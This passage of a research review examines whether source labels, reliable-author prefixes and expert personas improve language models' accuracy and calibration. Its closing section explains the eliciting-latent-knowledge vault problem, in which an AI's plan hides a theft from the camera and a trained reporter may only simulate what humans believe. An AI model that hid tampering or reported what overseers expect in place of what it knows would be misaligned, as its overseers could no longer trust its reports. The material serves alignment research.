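Tracking the bit therefore saves the bit's entropy, −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ). In base 2, this is 1 when half the sequences are true, 0.72 when 80% are and 0.08 when 99% are. If truths occur together and falsehoods occur together, training on prediction alone rewards a network for working out whether the text so far is truthful.

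Single-layer networks learned to do this even when 99% of the sequences were true. They memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches. A linear classifier could separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the networks began to assign lower probability to the correct attribute in false sequences.

A simplified version of the network shows how this can work. The network adds signals from the subject and the stated attribute. If the attribute is the one it has memorised for that subject, parts of the two signals cancel and leave a shorter vector. The next step rescales all vectors to the same length, which magnifies what remains, including the prediction for the second attribute. The network therefore predicts the second attribute more confidently after a true statement than after a false one.

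Large models show some of the same behaviour. When Ravfogel and colleagues put false sentences instead of true ones before a statement about which language someone speaks, the probability Llama 3 8B gave to the right answer fell by a factor of about 4.5. Shifting the model's activity in the direction that separates true statements from false ones tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences. Between steps 10,000 and 143,000 of Pythia-6.9B's training, the share of facts it completed correctly rose from 55% to 88%. Over the same steps, a classifier's score for telling whether the preceding sentences were true rose from 0.67 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, they found no evidence that rescaling produces the signal in Pythia.

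The signal also depends on familiar wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements without obscuring their content, by adding typos, reordering clauses or translating them into French and Spanish. In ten models, true and false statements became harder to separate as the wording became less like ordinary training text, even when the researchers trained new classifiers on the altered statements. This also held for questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. The network may be sorting statements by surface features, or it may be tracking accuracy but having trouble understanding the altered text.

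It is less certain whether falsehoods cluster in ordinary text. In a collection of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that 2.1% of the events with definite labels were "false", and that two events from one article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. A correct report that a minister did not resign would count as false, so the figures provide little evidence about unreliable authors.

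The experiment's definition of truth is also limited, because the "true" attribute in the artificial sequences is the one that most often follows its subject. By that standard, a superstition that most writers repeat would be true. The experiment shows that a network can tell authors apart without help from style, but not whether the network is tracking their accuracy or their agreement with other text.

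### Sources with a track record

If a model learns which sources to trust, it should learn more from a new statement by a source that has been right before. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested this with Pythia-2.8B in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra, and trained the model on questions and answers about them. Other training texts defined the strings, and each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings. One tag was reliable, meaning that its definitions always fitted the answers, while the unreliable tag's definitions never did.

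Next, they trained the model on definitions of new strings, with no questions about them. The model then answered questions about a new string more accurately if its definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. It disappeared when both tags had been right half the time and grew as the tags became more informative. When the tags were right about a definition's reliability 95% of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether the definition fitted the answers it had seen. The effect was first noticeable in models with a billion parameters.

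Random tags have no style or topic, so neither can explain the result. When asked directly whom a string stood for, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. This remains unexplained, though the model may have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to trust the reliable one. In the main experiment, linear classifiers could not recover from the model's activations which tag had introduced a string. The tag seems to have affected how much the model learned during training, but the model may not keep a record of the source that a later prompt could use.

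Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, studied style and track record together by training Llama 2 7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. When a newspaper-style biography conflicted with a novelistic one, the model gave the newspaper's version the higher probability 64% of the time. It favoured newspaper style over social media 61% of the time and good spelling over bad 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The preference for newspaper style was about as strong when the test sentences were novelistic, so the model was not just matching styles. In Pythia models, the preference grew with size.

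Neither biography of an invented person is true, so the preference must come from earlier training. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to trust features of text that usually agrees with other text. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of made-up newspapers and added unattributed biographies that supported one group or the other. The model had almost no preference when the groups had equal support, but otherwise it favoured the group that most of the added biographies had backed, even for people who had no added biographies. They could also cancel or reverse the model's existing preferences for certain styles by changing which styles agreed with the majority.

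These models therefore use style as evidence about a source, and they can revise how they use it. In this experiment, style signals agreement with other texts, because Li and colleagues varied only how many other texts backed each source.

### Web addresses as labels

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) labelled real text by source, much as the first layer of Demski's plan would. They put each document's web address in front of it for the first 90% of training, then left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion, averaged over ten tests.

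They then put a web address in front of test questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with no address, with the address of the message board 4chan, and with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster.

| Test | No address | 4chan | Fact Monster |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 54.7 | 53.6 | 60.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 48.4 | 47.8 | 52.4 |
| ARC, easy | 69.6 | 66.7 | 70.7 |
| ARC, challenge | 43.2 | 41.1 | 45.7 |

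Conditioning on a source changes the answers. Invented addresses, such as one for a quiz site, also raised the average score across ten tests from 56.7% to 57.2%. They made almost no difference to the ordinary model (55.7% and 55.8%), which fits Demski's argument that labels give more control than prompts.

These results are weaker evidence about reliability because Fact Monster differs from 4chan in topic and format as well as accuracy, and a trivia site resembles a set of test questions. Gao and colleagues also found that replacing each site's address with its own random string during training worked just as well, as did using short descriptions of a document's topic. They conclude that the labels help by grouping documents, but leave open whether the model learns anything about each group's quality. A more informative test would compare two health sites that cover the same diseases in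 the same style but differ in how often they are right.

Later work has found limits to such labels. *Beyond URLs* (2025) compares several types and reports that only detailed ones, such as full web addresses or finely graded quality scores, noticeably speed up training. A label that said only "reliable" or "unreliable" may therefore be too coarse to help. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, on text generated from artificial grammars, networks trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden source of a short text. This could be a problem for a readout whose prompt is a brief heading and a question.

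### Stated sources in newer models

More recent studies test models on sources named in the prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two tables about an invented person, place or product. Each table named an invented source, and the two differed in one fact. Since both tables had the same format, writing style could not affect the choice. Eleven of the models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference, even though repetition adds no evidence. Also, in 38 of 195 comparisons, a model asked which type of source was more credible chose the one its answers had favoured less.

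*The SMeL Test* (2025) found a similar gap. Its prompts told models to disregard untrustworthy sources and say "I don't know" if they had nothing better. Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most nearly always repeated the untrustworthy claim. The models did much better on another task involving sources of different quality, so they can probably tell good sources from bad but tend to copy text from the prompt anyway.

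Stating a source's accuracy as a number affects some models much more than others. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed a wrong answer to a source and described the source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Increasing the stated accuracy from 20% to 90% raised Gemma's rate of adopting the wrong answer from 1.3% to 58.6% and Claude's from 2.6% to 20.3%. The rates for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B changed little.

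*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested Gemma and Qwen on questions with four options. A source that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing, so it should have no influence. A source that is never right should make the option it chooses less likely. Both models moved substantially towards the source's option with either kind of source. They also moved further for a source described as 1% reliable than for one described as 5% reliable.

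These experiments test whether a model uses the information it is given about a source, not whether it learned in training who tends to be right. They still matter for the proposal because a heading that describes a reliable author works only if the model responds correctly to the description.

### Truth against a consistent falsehood

None of this evidence separates accuracy from agreement. In an essay on how models give truthful answers, Owain Evans, a co-author of *Truthful AI*, suggests that a model answering without written reasoning takes something like a vote among the human answers it has memorised, giving more weight to sources that resemble truthful ones. Accuracy and agreement would usually go together in such a vote because scattered errors would cancel out, but an error that most sources shared would win.

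Krestnikov (2026) tested this difference directly in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. He trained networks on mathematical problems that each appeared twice in the same format, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured the probability of the correct solution as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong solution his program could have produced. A network that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

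When the errors were random, a network with 86 million parameters chose the correct solution 59.0% of the time. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, it chose the correct solution 48.8% of the time, and the shortfall from 50% came from a difference in length between the solutions. The pattern held up to 3 billion parameters, with 56.6% against random errors and 49.3% against a consistent rule. So the networks modestly preferred correct solutions to random errors but not to consistent ones, as the agreement reading predicts. The exception was a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem. The correct solution was chosen over that rule's solution 55.6% of the time, and Krestnikov has no full explanation for this.

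The networks were trained on little besides the problems, and that text contained no outcomes that would contradict a false rule. Ordinary text records failed predictions, which could help a network detect a consistent error. Krestnikov reports that a consistent rule did worse in a variant of the problems with chained verification steps, but only on an older measure that can exaggerate such preferences. A stronger experiment would train a network on text in which a majority share a consistent error, a minority are right, and the reported measurements fit only the minority's view. If the network then favored the minority's answers to new questions too, it would be tracking accuracy rather than agreement.

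## What truthful and expert prompts do to accuracy and confidence

The easiest way to condition a model on a reliable author is to describe one in the prompt. Text that tells a model who is speaking, such as "you are a physicist", is called a persona prompt. Researchers have tested thousands of these, mostly to see whether they make answers more accurate. They have rarely tested whether persona prompts make the model's probabilities a better guide to the truth, which matters more for the proposal.

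### Professor Smith

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 short questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They tried the first batch on the largest version of GPT-3, a base model, and discarded the questions it consistently answered correctly. They used what they learned to write 380 more without testing them. They were looking for imitative falsehoods, which are false statements common enough in the training text that a good predictor of that text will give them a high probability.

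An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. "I have no comment" is therefore truthful, so Lin and colleagues also recorded whether each answer was informative. Their default prompt consisted of six questions with sensible answers, including "I have no comment" in reply to a request for the square root of banana. The helpful prompt put a paragraph before the same six questions about a Professor Smith, who was told to take each question literally, research it carefully, avoid common myths and say "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The harmful prompt contained three answers from a believer in conspiracy theories and crystals. A chat prompt imitated two people online, one thanking the other for an earlier answer, and did not mention expertise.

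| Prompt for the largest GPT-3 | Truthful (%) | Informative (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| Helpful | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |
| Harmful | 12.5 | 97.7 | 10.9 |
| Chat | 47.5 | 75.0 | 23.3 |
| None | 28.9 | 94.0 | 23.4 |

A person who answered 250 of the questions was truthful on 94% and both truthful and informative on 87%.

The helpful prompt nearly tripled GPT-3's share of truthful answers, but mainly by increasing the number that were uninformative. Truthful but uninformative answers rose from 2% to 37% of the total, while answers that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18% to 21%.

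With the helpful prompt, the share of GPT-3's answers that were informative but false fell from 79% to 42%. The share that were both truthful and informative stayed above the roughly 12% expected if GPT-3 had withheld answers at random. GPT-3 therefore had some information about which of its usual answers were false, and the helpful prompt led it to use that information. Even so, about two thirds of its informative answers as Professor Smith were false.

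The paragraph combined a trustworthy speaker with an instruction to say nothing when unsure, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The chat prompt contained neither and still raised truthfulness to 47.5%.

With the default prompt, larger models were less truthful. The smallest GPT-3 model (350 million parameters) was truthful on 37% of the questions, compared with 20% for the largest (175 billion). When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest answered "You smash a mirror" and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Part of the smallest model's advantage came from uninformative answers like this one, since only 14% of its answers were both truthful and informative. But larger models also did worse at choosing between fixed true and false answers, where a vague answer was not an option, and no model did significantly better than guessing.

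Lin and colleagues also changed a few words in each question to remove the misconception, for example by asking about a white cat instead of a black one. Larger models did better on these altered questions. The most likely explanation is that a larger model predicts its training text more accurately, including the myths.

This trend ended early. By 2022, several models with further training or more carefully filtered training text did better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3 had, and their scores rose with scale at the largest sizes. Current models are far more capable, although there seem to be no published TruthfulQA scores for the leading models of 2026. A high score would also mean less now, because the questions and answers have been public since 2021 and newer models may well have trained on them.

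### Expert labels

Lin and colleagues expected truthful prompts to help larger models even more. Later researchers found mostly small effects when they tried simpler prompts, usually a sentence or two naming an expert, on much better models, nearly all of them post-trained.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine post-trained models on 21,575 questions from 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Some prompts named an expert in the task's field, such as "an expert in biology". Others named an expert that another model had chosen to suit each question, at one of three levels of specialization, such as history, ancient history or Minoan civilization. Depending on the model and the type of expert, accuracy fell significantly in 0% to 22% of the tasks. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with experts at the middle level improving its accuracy in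 37% of the tasks and lowering it in none. With the most specialized experts, Gemma 2 27B did worse in 22% of the tasks and better in 11%.

Across all models and tasks, accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points with each step towards a narrower speciality, by 0.7 with each additional level of education and by 0.2 with each step closer to the right field. These effects are statistically significant but tiny. The narrow labels may also help by naming the topic, because "an expert in Minoan civilization" indicates what the question is about. A prompt that named the topic without mentioning an expert would test this.

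Irrelevant details sometimes had much larger effects. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the models a name, such as Gustavo or Yumi, or a favourite colour, and took the worst result for each task among twelve names or six colours. Accuracy fell by almost 30 points in the worst cases. The worst result exaggerates the effect of a typical name, but names and colours also lowered accuracy on average. Instructions to ignore such details helped only the models with at least 70 billion parameters. A difference between prompts with and without a reliable-author heading could therefore come from having any heading at all.

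In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested expert prompts on harder questions. They gave six models from OpenAI and Google 198 PhD-level science questions and 300 questions in engineering, law and chemistry, repeating each question 25 times. The expert prompts began "You are a world-class expert in", followed by a field. On the science questions, no expert prompt significantly improved any model's accuracy, even when the field matched. On the other set, expert prompts significantly helped only Gemini 2.0 Flash. All five helped it, whatever their field, and the engineering prompt raised its accuracy by 8.9 points.

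Prompts that described an ignorant speaker often lowered accuracy. On the science questions, o4-mini did worse when prompted as a layperson, a young child or a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese. The only significant gain on those questions came from the young-child prompt, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 points. Since that prompt produced a gain without describing an expert, the 8.9-point gain from the engineering-expert prompt is weak evidence that expertise was the cause. When the prompt described an expert from the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in about 11 of every 25 attempts, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

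Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert prompts improved performance on some types of tasks and harmed it on others. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. In one example from a different test, Mistral 7B correctly gave the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but with a mathematics expert persona it counted nine ways of rolling less than 3 instead of one.

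Hu and colleagues also had a model grade open-ended answers out of ten. Expert prompts raised scores in five of eight categories, including extracting information from text (by 0.65) and science (by 0.60), and lowered them in coding (by 0.65), the humanities and mathematics. A safety-monitor persona raised the refusal rate for one set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that persona prompts put a model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts, but they did not test this.

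The higher science scores may owe more to presentation than to knowledge. Hu and colleagues think the expert prompt produced the kind of structured answers that the grading model scored higher. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 38 expert roles and 1,140 questions. The roles made answers sound more expert and better organised but also less readable and less direct, and made little difference to overall quality.

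### Why earlier studies found gains

Some earlier studies were more positive. Kong and colleagues improved models' performance on several reasoning tests by assigning them a role. For a task about flipping coins, the role was a coin. A coin has no expertise, so at least some of the benefit probably came from something other than conditioning on a knowledgeable author.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. Fifteen tested only OpenAI's models, often without specifying which. Some did not test the same prompts without a persona, and one used a stronger model to process the persona's answers, so its gains may have come from that model.

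The models and the scoring also differ between studies. Hu and colleagues found that models trained on another model's written reasoning did better in reasoning, coding and science with any persona, and that an expert in the right field added little or nothing over a random one. They think the extra text simply triggered longer reasoning. In a study of such models with no random persona for comparison, this gain would look like an effect of expertise. Expert personas would also tend to do better in studies that graded presentation, but not in those that checked answers against a key.

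These differences explain much of the disagreement but probably not all of it. Basil and colleagues found that a persona could greatly raise or lower performance on a single question even when the average hardly moved. The choice of questions can therefore affect the result of a small study.

### Simulated forecasters

Forecasting is closer to the proposal because the answers are numbers and the outcomes are unknown when the training data end. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on 100 yes-or-no questions about events in December 2024. One prompt told the model to act as a superforecaster, a person with an outstanding forecasting record. The measure of accuracy was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. A perfect forecaster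 scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The superforecaster prompt improved the score by only 0.001 across four models, and a longer version improved it by 0.002 across six. Neither difference was significant. The shorter prompt did make the forecasts more confident. They were 17.1 points from 50% on average, compared with 13.4 for the plain prompt.

Calibration can change while the Brier score stays the same. Suppose 60% of a set of events happen. A forecaster who gives each event 60% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. Another forecaster divides the events into two equal groups, of which 70% and 50% happen, but gives them 80% and 40%. Separating the groups lowers this forecaster's score by 0.01, and being 10 points off in each raises it by 0.01, so the result is also 0.24. A persona could make forecasts more discriminating and less calibrated in the same way. To rule this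 out, Schoenegger and colleagues would need to report the calibration and discrimination components of the score separately.

Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, asked GPT-4o to forecast inflation, growth and unemployment in the euro area as each of 2,368 economic experts, and compared these forecasts with 100 made without a persona. The personas did not measurably improve accuracy, and their forecasts hardly differed from one another. In a typical round of the survey, the middle half of the personas gave the same forecast for the current year's inflation, although human forecasters disagreed.

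Hansen and colleagues had earlier found the opposite in a similar US survey, where removing the personas made forecasts less accurate. They based their personas on the backgrounds of real participants, whereas Iadisernia and Camassa selected short descriptions from a large public collection. This may explain the conflicting results, but nobody seems to have tested it. Iadisernia and Camassa also kept only neutral experts in European monetary policy and gave them all the same economic data. Their result therefore shows that swapping one suitable expert for another matters little, but it is weaker evidence about swapping an unreliable author for a reliable one.

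In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), participants helped by a model with the superforecaster prompt were not significantly more accurate than those helped by a deliberately noisy version, although both groups were more accurate than a control group.

### Confidence follows the role

An expert prompt can raise a model's confidence without improving its answers. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B were overconfident in expert roles and underconfident in layperson roles, while their accuracy stayed about the same.

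Gao described this fault in behaviour cloning. If a real expert would be right 95% of the time, a model playing the expert may say it is 95% sure of answers that are right only 60% of the time. The probabilities the model gave to the possible answers before choosing one could still be well calibrated. Overconfident statements from simulated experts are therefore not evidence against a readout that uses those probabilities.

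Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that six post-trained models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared as the user's. They gave each model a question with one of its four possible answers, placed in either the assistant's or the user's part of the conversation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The difference averaged 16 points when the researchers read the probability of the word "true", 18 points when the models stated a percentage and 27 points when they chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". Presenting the answer as the user's also improved calibration.

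The researchers inserted all four answers in turn, three of them wrong, so the extra confidence came from the position of the text and not from the models having chosen the answers. This experiment confirms that the proposal should not have a simulated author assess an answer already attributed to that author.

The same study compares ways of asking for confidence. The table shows the calibration gap on these answers, averaged over the six models, when the researchers simply asked about each answer.

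| Measure of confidence | Base models | Post-trained models in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 10 points | 29 points |
| Stated percentage | 39 points | 61 points |
| Chosen phrase | 34 points | 50 points |

Only a quarter of the answers were correct, so a model that always gave 90% would have a gap of 65 points between confidence and accuracy. The post-trained models' stated percentages had a gap almost that large. In theory, the mean stated probability is the better readout for questions on which well-informed people may be unsure, but in these models the probability of "true" was much better calibrated than the stated percentage, especially in base models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the single percentage each model generated, and the mean over all the percentages it could have generated might do better.

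In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on eight sets of questions with fixed answers. Each model answered and rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared this rating with the probability the model assigned to its answer. The average correlation across individual questions was only 0.135, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is partly because many models gave nearly every answer a high rating, which left little room for the rating to vary with the probability.

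They also put approval, criticism or irrelevant remarks before the questions. The remarks that raised the models' ratings did not bring those ratings closer to the answer probabilities. A persona prompt could likewise change a model's stated confidence without changing its answer probabilities. Researchers therefore have to measure a readout directly to know whether a reliable-author prefix improves it.

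Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, varied the speaker's personality instead of their expertise. Five models rated how relevant documents were to search queries, from 0 to 3, and gave their confidence from 0 to 100. They did so without a personality prompt and with prompts for high or low levels of five traits, such as conscientiousness and neuroticism.

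The highly conscientious persona was confident when it was right but too confident when it was wrong. The highly neurotic persona was less overconfident but tended to doubt its correct judgements. The persona with low conscientiousness struck the best balance between these two errors. A description that suggests reliability to a human reader therefore need not make a model's confidence more reliable. However, the study measures agreement with human judges of relevance, and balancing the two errors well is not the same as calibration.

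Chen and colleagues also trained a classifier on the judgements and confidence scores of all eleven versions. It did better than the best single persona, and removing the confidence scores made it worse. This may be because no single persona expressed everything the model could contribute to the task. But the classifier also learned from human labels, and combining several noisy judgements often helps even when none of them contains special information.

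### Does a persona have the right views?

A prompt describing a person can change a model's answers without making them match that person's. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, compared models' answers with US survey responses. In 57% to 70% of comparisons, the models correctly predicted which of two groups was more likely to give a particular answer. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Two halves of the human sample agreed with each other 95% of the time, so most of the models' errors were not due to noise in the surveys.

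In six of eight comparisons, the version of a model that changed its answers more in response to a persona was worse at matching the people it was imitating. The version that changed more was always the one with more training. Much of its error came from probabilities that were too extreme, and rescaling them all by one factor nearly removed the difference between versions. Rescaling could not correct cases where a model ranked two groups in the wrong order.

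The effects also depended on the rest of the prompt. Zhou and colleagues found that, in all six pairs of models tested, the pattern of persona effects under one wording predicted the effects after rewording less well than a newly fitted pattern did. They also found that, in base models, a single trait inside a long personal profile had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had alone. A label for reliability might similarly lose most of its influence inside a detailed heading.

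The models were small (7 to 9 billion parameters), and the survey groups were demographic, such as people of different ages. A model may be much better at predicting what doctors say about drugs than how older and younger voters differ, because doctors have written a great deal about drugs. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that a model predicts what a careful doctor would say just because its answers change when the prompt mentions "a careful doctor".

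### What a null result can mean

If a reliable-author prefix makes no difference to a model's accuracy, the Assistant, the character that post-training produces, may already answer as a reliable author, the prefix may change only the style of the answers, or the default answers may already use everything the model knows about the questions. These explanations have different implications for the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

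| Explanation | Reliable author, base model | Reliable author, post-trained model | Ignorant author |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Assistant is already reliable | Probabilities improve, especially on popular myths | Little change | Probabilities get worse |
| The label changes only style | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| The model has no more to give | No improvement | No improvement | Probabilities may get worse |

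Layperson and toddler prompts lower accuracy, which suggests that labels change more than style. This evidence is not conclusive, because a post-trained model may interpret "you are a toddler" as an instruction to make mistakes. The model would need to know which answers are wrong to follow that instruction, but not which real authors are reliable.

The helpful prompt greatly changed what GPT-3, a base model, said, while expert labels make little difference to later, post-trained models. This contrast fits the idea that the Assistant is already reliable. But the comparison also involves other differences. Basil and colleagues used a standard instruction that describes the model as "a very intelligent assistant", so their models had a mild expert prompt even without a persona. The Professor Smith paragraph included an instruction to withhold uncertain answers, and Lin and colleagues had chosen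 questions on which GPT-3 did badly.

The explanation that the model lacks the knowledge to do better is most plausible for the PhD-level questions, since a model cannot use chemistry it never learned, whatever title the prompt gives it. It is less plausible for GPT-3 on popular myths, because GPT-3 selectively declined to comment when it answered as Professor Smith, which suggests that it had information it was not otherwise using. The right explanation may therefore depend on the question.

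If the label changes only style, it does not select reliable authors, and researchers need another way to specify them. If the model already answers as accurately as it can, the prefix is unnecessary but harmless. If the Assistant is already reliable, its default probabilities still may not be the credences the proposal requires, because post-training usually improves accuracy but damages calibration. A base model with a suitable prefix might then be a better source of probabilities.

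Accuracy alone is not enough to test whether a prefix improves a model's credences, because it depends only on which answer has the highest probability. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and gives every answer it chooses a probability of 0.95. If a prefix lowers all these probabilities to 0.70, accuracy stays at 70%, but the calibration gap falls from 25 points to zero. On a question about a popular myth, a prefix might raise the probability of the true answer from 0.15 to 0.45 while the myth remains the most probable answer. The credence has improved greatly, but the question still counts as wrong.

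### The missing experiment

Few studies have tested calibration under expert or forecaster personas. Nobody seems to have published the most important test for the proposal, which would compare the calibration of answer probabilities with and without a reliable-author prefix, on base models and on post-trained versions of the same models.

The researchers would ask each model yes-or-no questions about a balanced set of true and false claims. The set should include ordinary facts, popular myths and events that took place after the training data ended. A reliable author should differ most from the average one on the myths. The recent events are useful because the model cannot recall what experts wrote about them. Each claim should also appear in negated form, so that a habit of answering "no" is not mistaken for knowledge.

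A test would need at least five conditions: no prefix, a neutral heading, an expert label, a description of someone who says only what is true, and an unreliable author. The headings should be equally long and come in several wordings, because even a name or favourite colour can matter a lot. Post-trained models should answer both with and without the chat format, because the format itself affects calibration.

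The main measure would be the assent ratio, taken before the model generates any of its answer. The researchers should also report the total probability of "yes" and "no", because the ratio means little if that total is small. They could collect stated percentages in separate runs and average them.

Calibration alone is not a sufficient score. If half the claims are true, a model that gives every claim 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish true claims from false ones. Splitting the Brier score into its two parts would show whether the prefix helped the model make that distinction or only made its probabilities more or less extreme. As a further control, the researchers could rescale the log odds from the plain prompt by a single factor, chosen on separate questions, and test whether the prefix does better than this rescaling.

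The experiment needs a fairly large number of claims. With ten bands of probability and 100 independent claims in each, the observed share of true claims in a middle band has a standard error of about 5 points, which could hide a useful improvement. With 1,000 claims per band, it falls to about 1.6 points. Using the same claims with every prefix would make the comparisons more precise.

Good calibration would show that the readout is useful, but not that it measures the model's own credence, which may itself be miscalibrated. Applying Smolin and Wilder's method without the prefix would give credences to compare the readout with. A prefix might improve calibration while moving the readout further from those credences, which would make the readout more useful for forecasting but less accurate as a measure of what the model believes.

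## Recovering a simulated human's belief

A reliable-author prefix makes a model predict what some person would say, so an accurate prediction leaves out any information that the model has and the person lacks. The same difficulty arises for any AI system trained to answer questions. AI safety researchers call it the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is information that a system has and that the people questioning it cannot check directly.

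### The guarded diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, introduce the problem with a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's machinery. The system contains a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a plan, which is a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many plans and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best to people.

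Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. The predicted footage would look perfect. But the predictor could hardly predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond without taking the tampering into account, so the information people need is somewhere inside the predictor.

A natural remedy is to add a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Developers would train the reporter on scenes simple enough that people are sure of the answers, and hope it also answers correctly about scenes people cannot judge.

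Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. Suppose the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space, while a person thinks in terms of whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The direct translator looks up the diamond's position in the predictor's record and converts it into the person's terms, so it reports what the person should believe given what the predictor has worked out. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions, and reports what a person who saw them would believe.

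| Scene | In the training set? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly carries it off | Yes | No | No |
| A thief clumsily covers the camera and takes it | Yes | No | No |
| Undetectable tampering hides a theft | No | No | Yes |

The two reporters give the same answers on every scene in the training set, so training penalises them equally. If people label some scenes wrongly, the human simulator does better because it copies their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues do not claim that training would produce the human simulator. They want a method that works even in the worst case, so it is enough that training could produce it.

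The Alignment Research Center, which published their report, then offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* groups the proposals by the counterexamples that defeat them. Many proposals relied on the fact that a direct translator distinguishes a safe diamond from a well-hidden theft, and would have rewarded reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could also vary its answers by using that state as a random seed to choose among the possibilities a person would consider.

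Another proposal is to penalise abrupt changes in answers between similar cases during training. In the example, a thief hides the room behind a screen showing a film of it, and gets the screen up a little faster on each attempt. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the footage, so viewers cannot notice it. The direct translator gives almost the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". The counterexample is a predictor whose own internal state jumps. For instance, it might store sentences about the world, where inserting "not" changes the state only slightly but greatly changes the facts described.

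### Human simulation on purpose

Using a reliable-author prefix means deliberately prompting the network to simulate a human, which in the vault example is an accident that developers hope to avoid. The reliable authors in the training text are people, so the better a network predicts them, the more faithfully it reproduces the limits of their knowledge. Choosing a better author helps only up to the level of the best-informed people.

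Recovering a simulated human's belief instead of the network's does no harm on questions where well-informed people have at least as much information as the network, which is probably true of most questions that anyone has written about at length. It causes problems when the network has combined evidence that no single person has read together.

A base model has one advantage over the vault's reporter because it can predict many kinds of text besides an expert's opinion, including tables of results that no expert has seen yet. Comparing these predictions can reveal that the expert's answer leaves something out.

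### The fabricated trial

Suppose a famous trial found that a drug works, and every informed writer cites it, but its data were fabricated. The published tables show faint signs of this, such as too few odd digits and groups of patients who resemble each other too closely. No writer has mentioned these signs, but a model trained on the tables and on thousands of honest ones detects them. When asked to continue an article by a reliable author, the model gives a probability of 0.95 that the author says the drug works, but when asked to continue the report of a large replication, it gives a probability of 0.3 that the replication succeeds.

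To compare the two numbers, suppose that the replication would succeed with probability 0.9 if the drug works and 0.05 if it does not. A coherent model with credence c in the drug would then satisfy

0.9c + 0.05(1 − c) = 0.3

which gives a c of about 0.29. If its credence were 0.95, it would give the replication a probability of about 0.86.

Both of the model's predictions may be accurate. A reliable author at the time would very probably endorse the drug, and the replication would very probably fail. The meaning of "well-informed" in the description of the author determines which prediction reflects the model's credence in the drug.

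| The author is ... | Probability of "yes, the drug works" |
|---|---|
| The best-informed specialist of the day | 0.95 |
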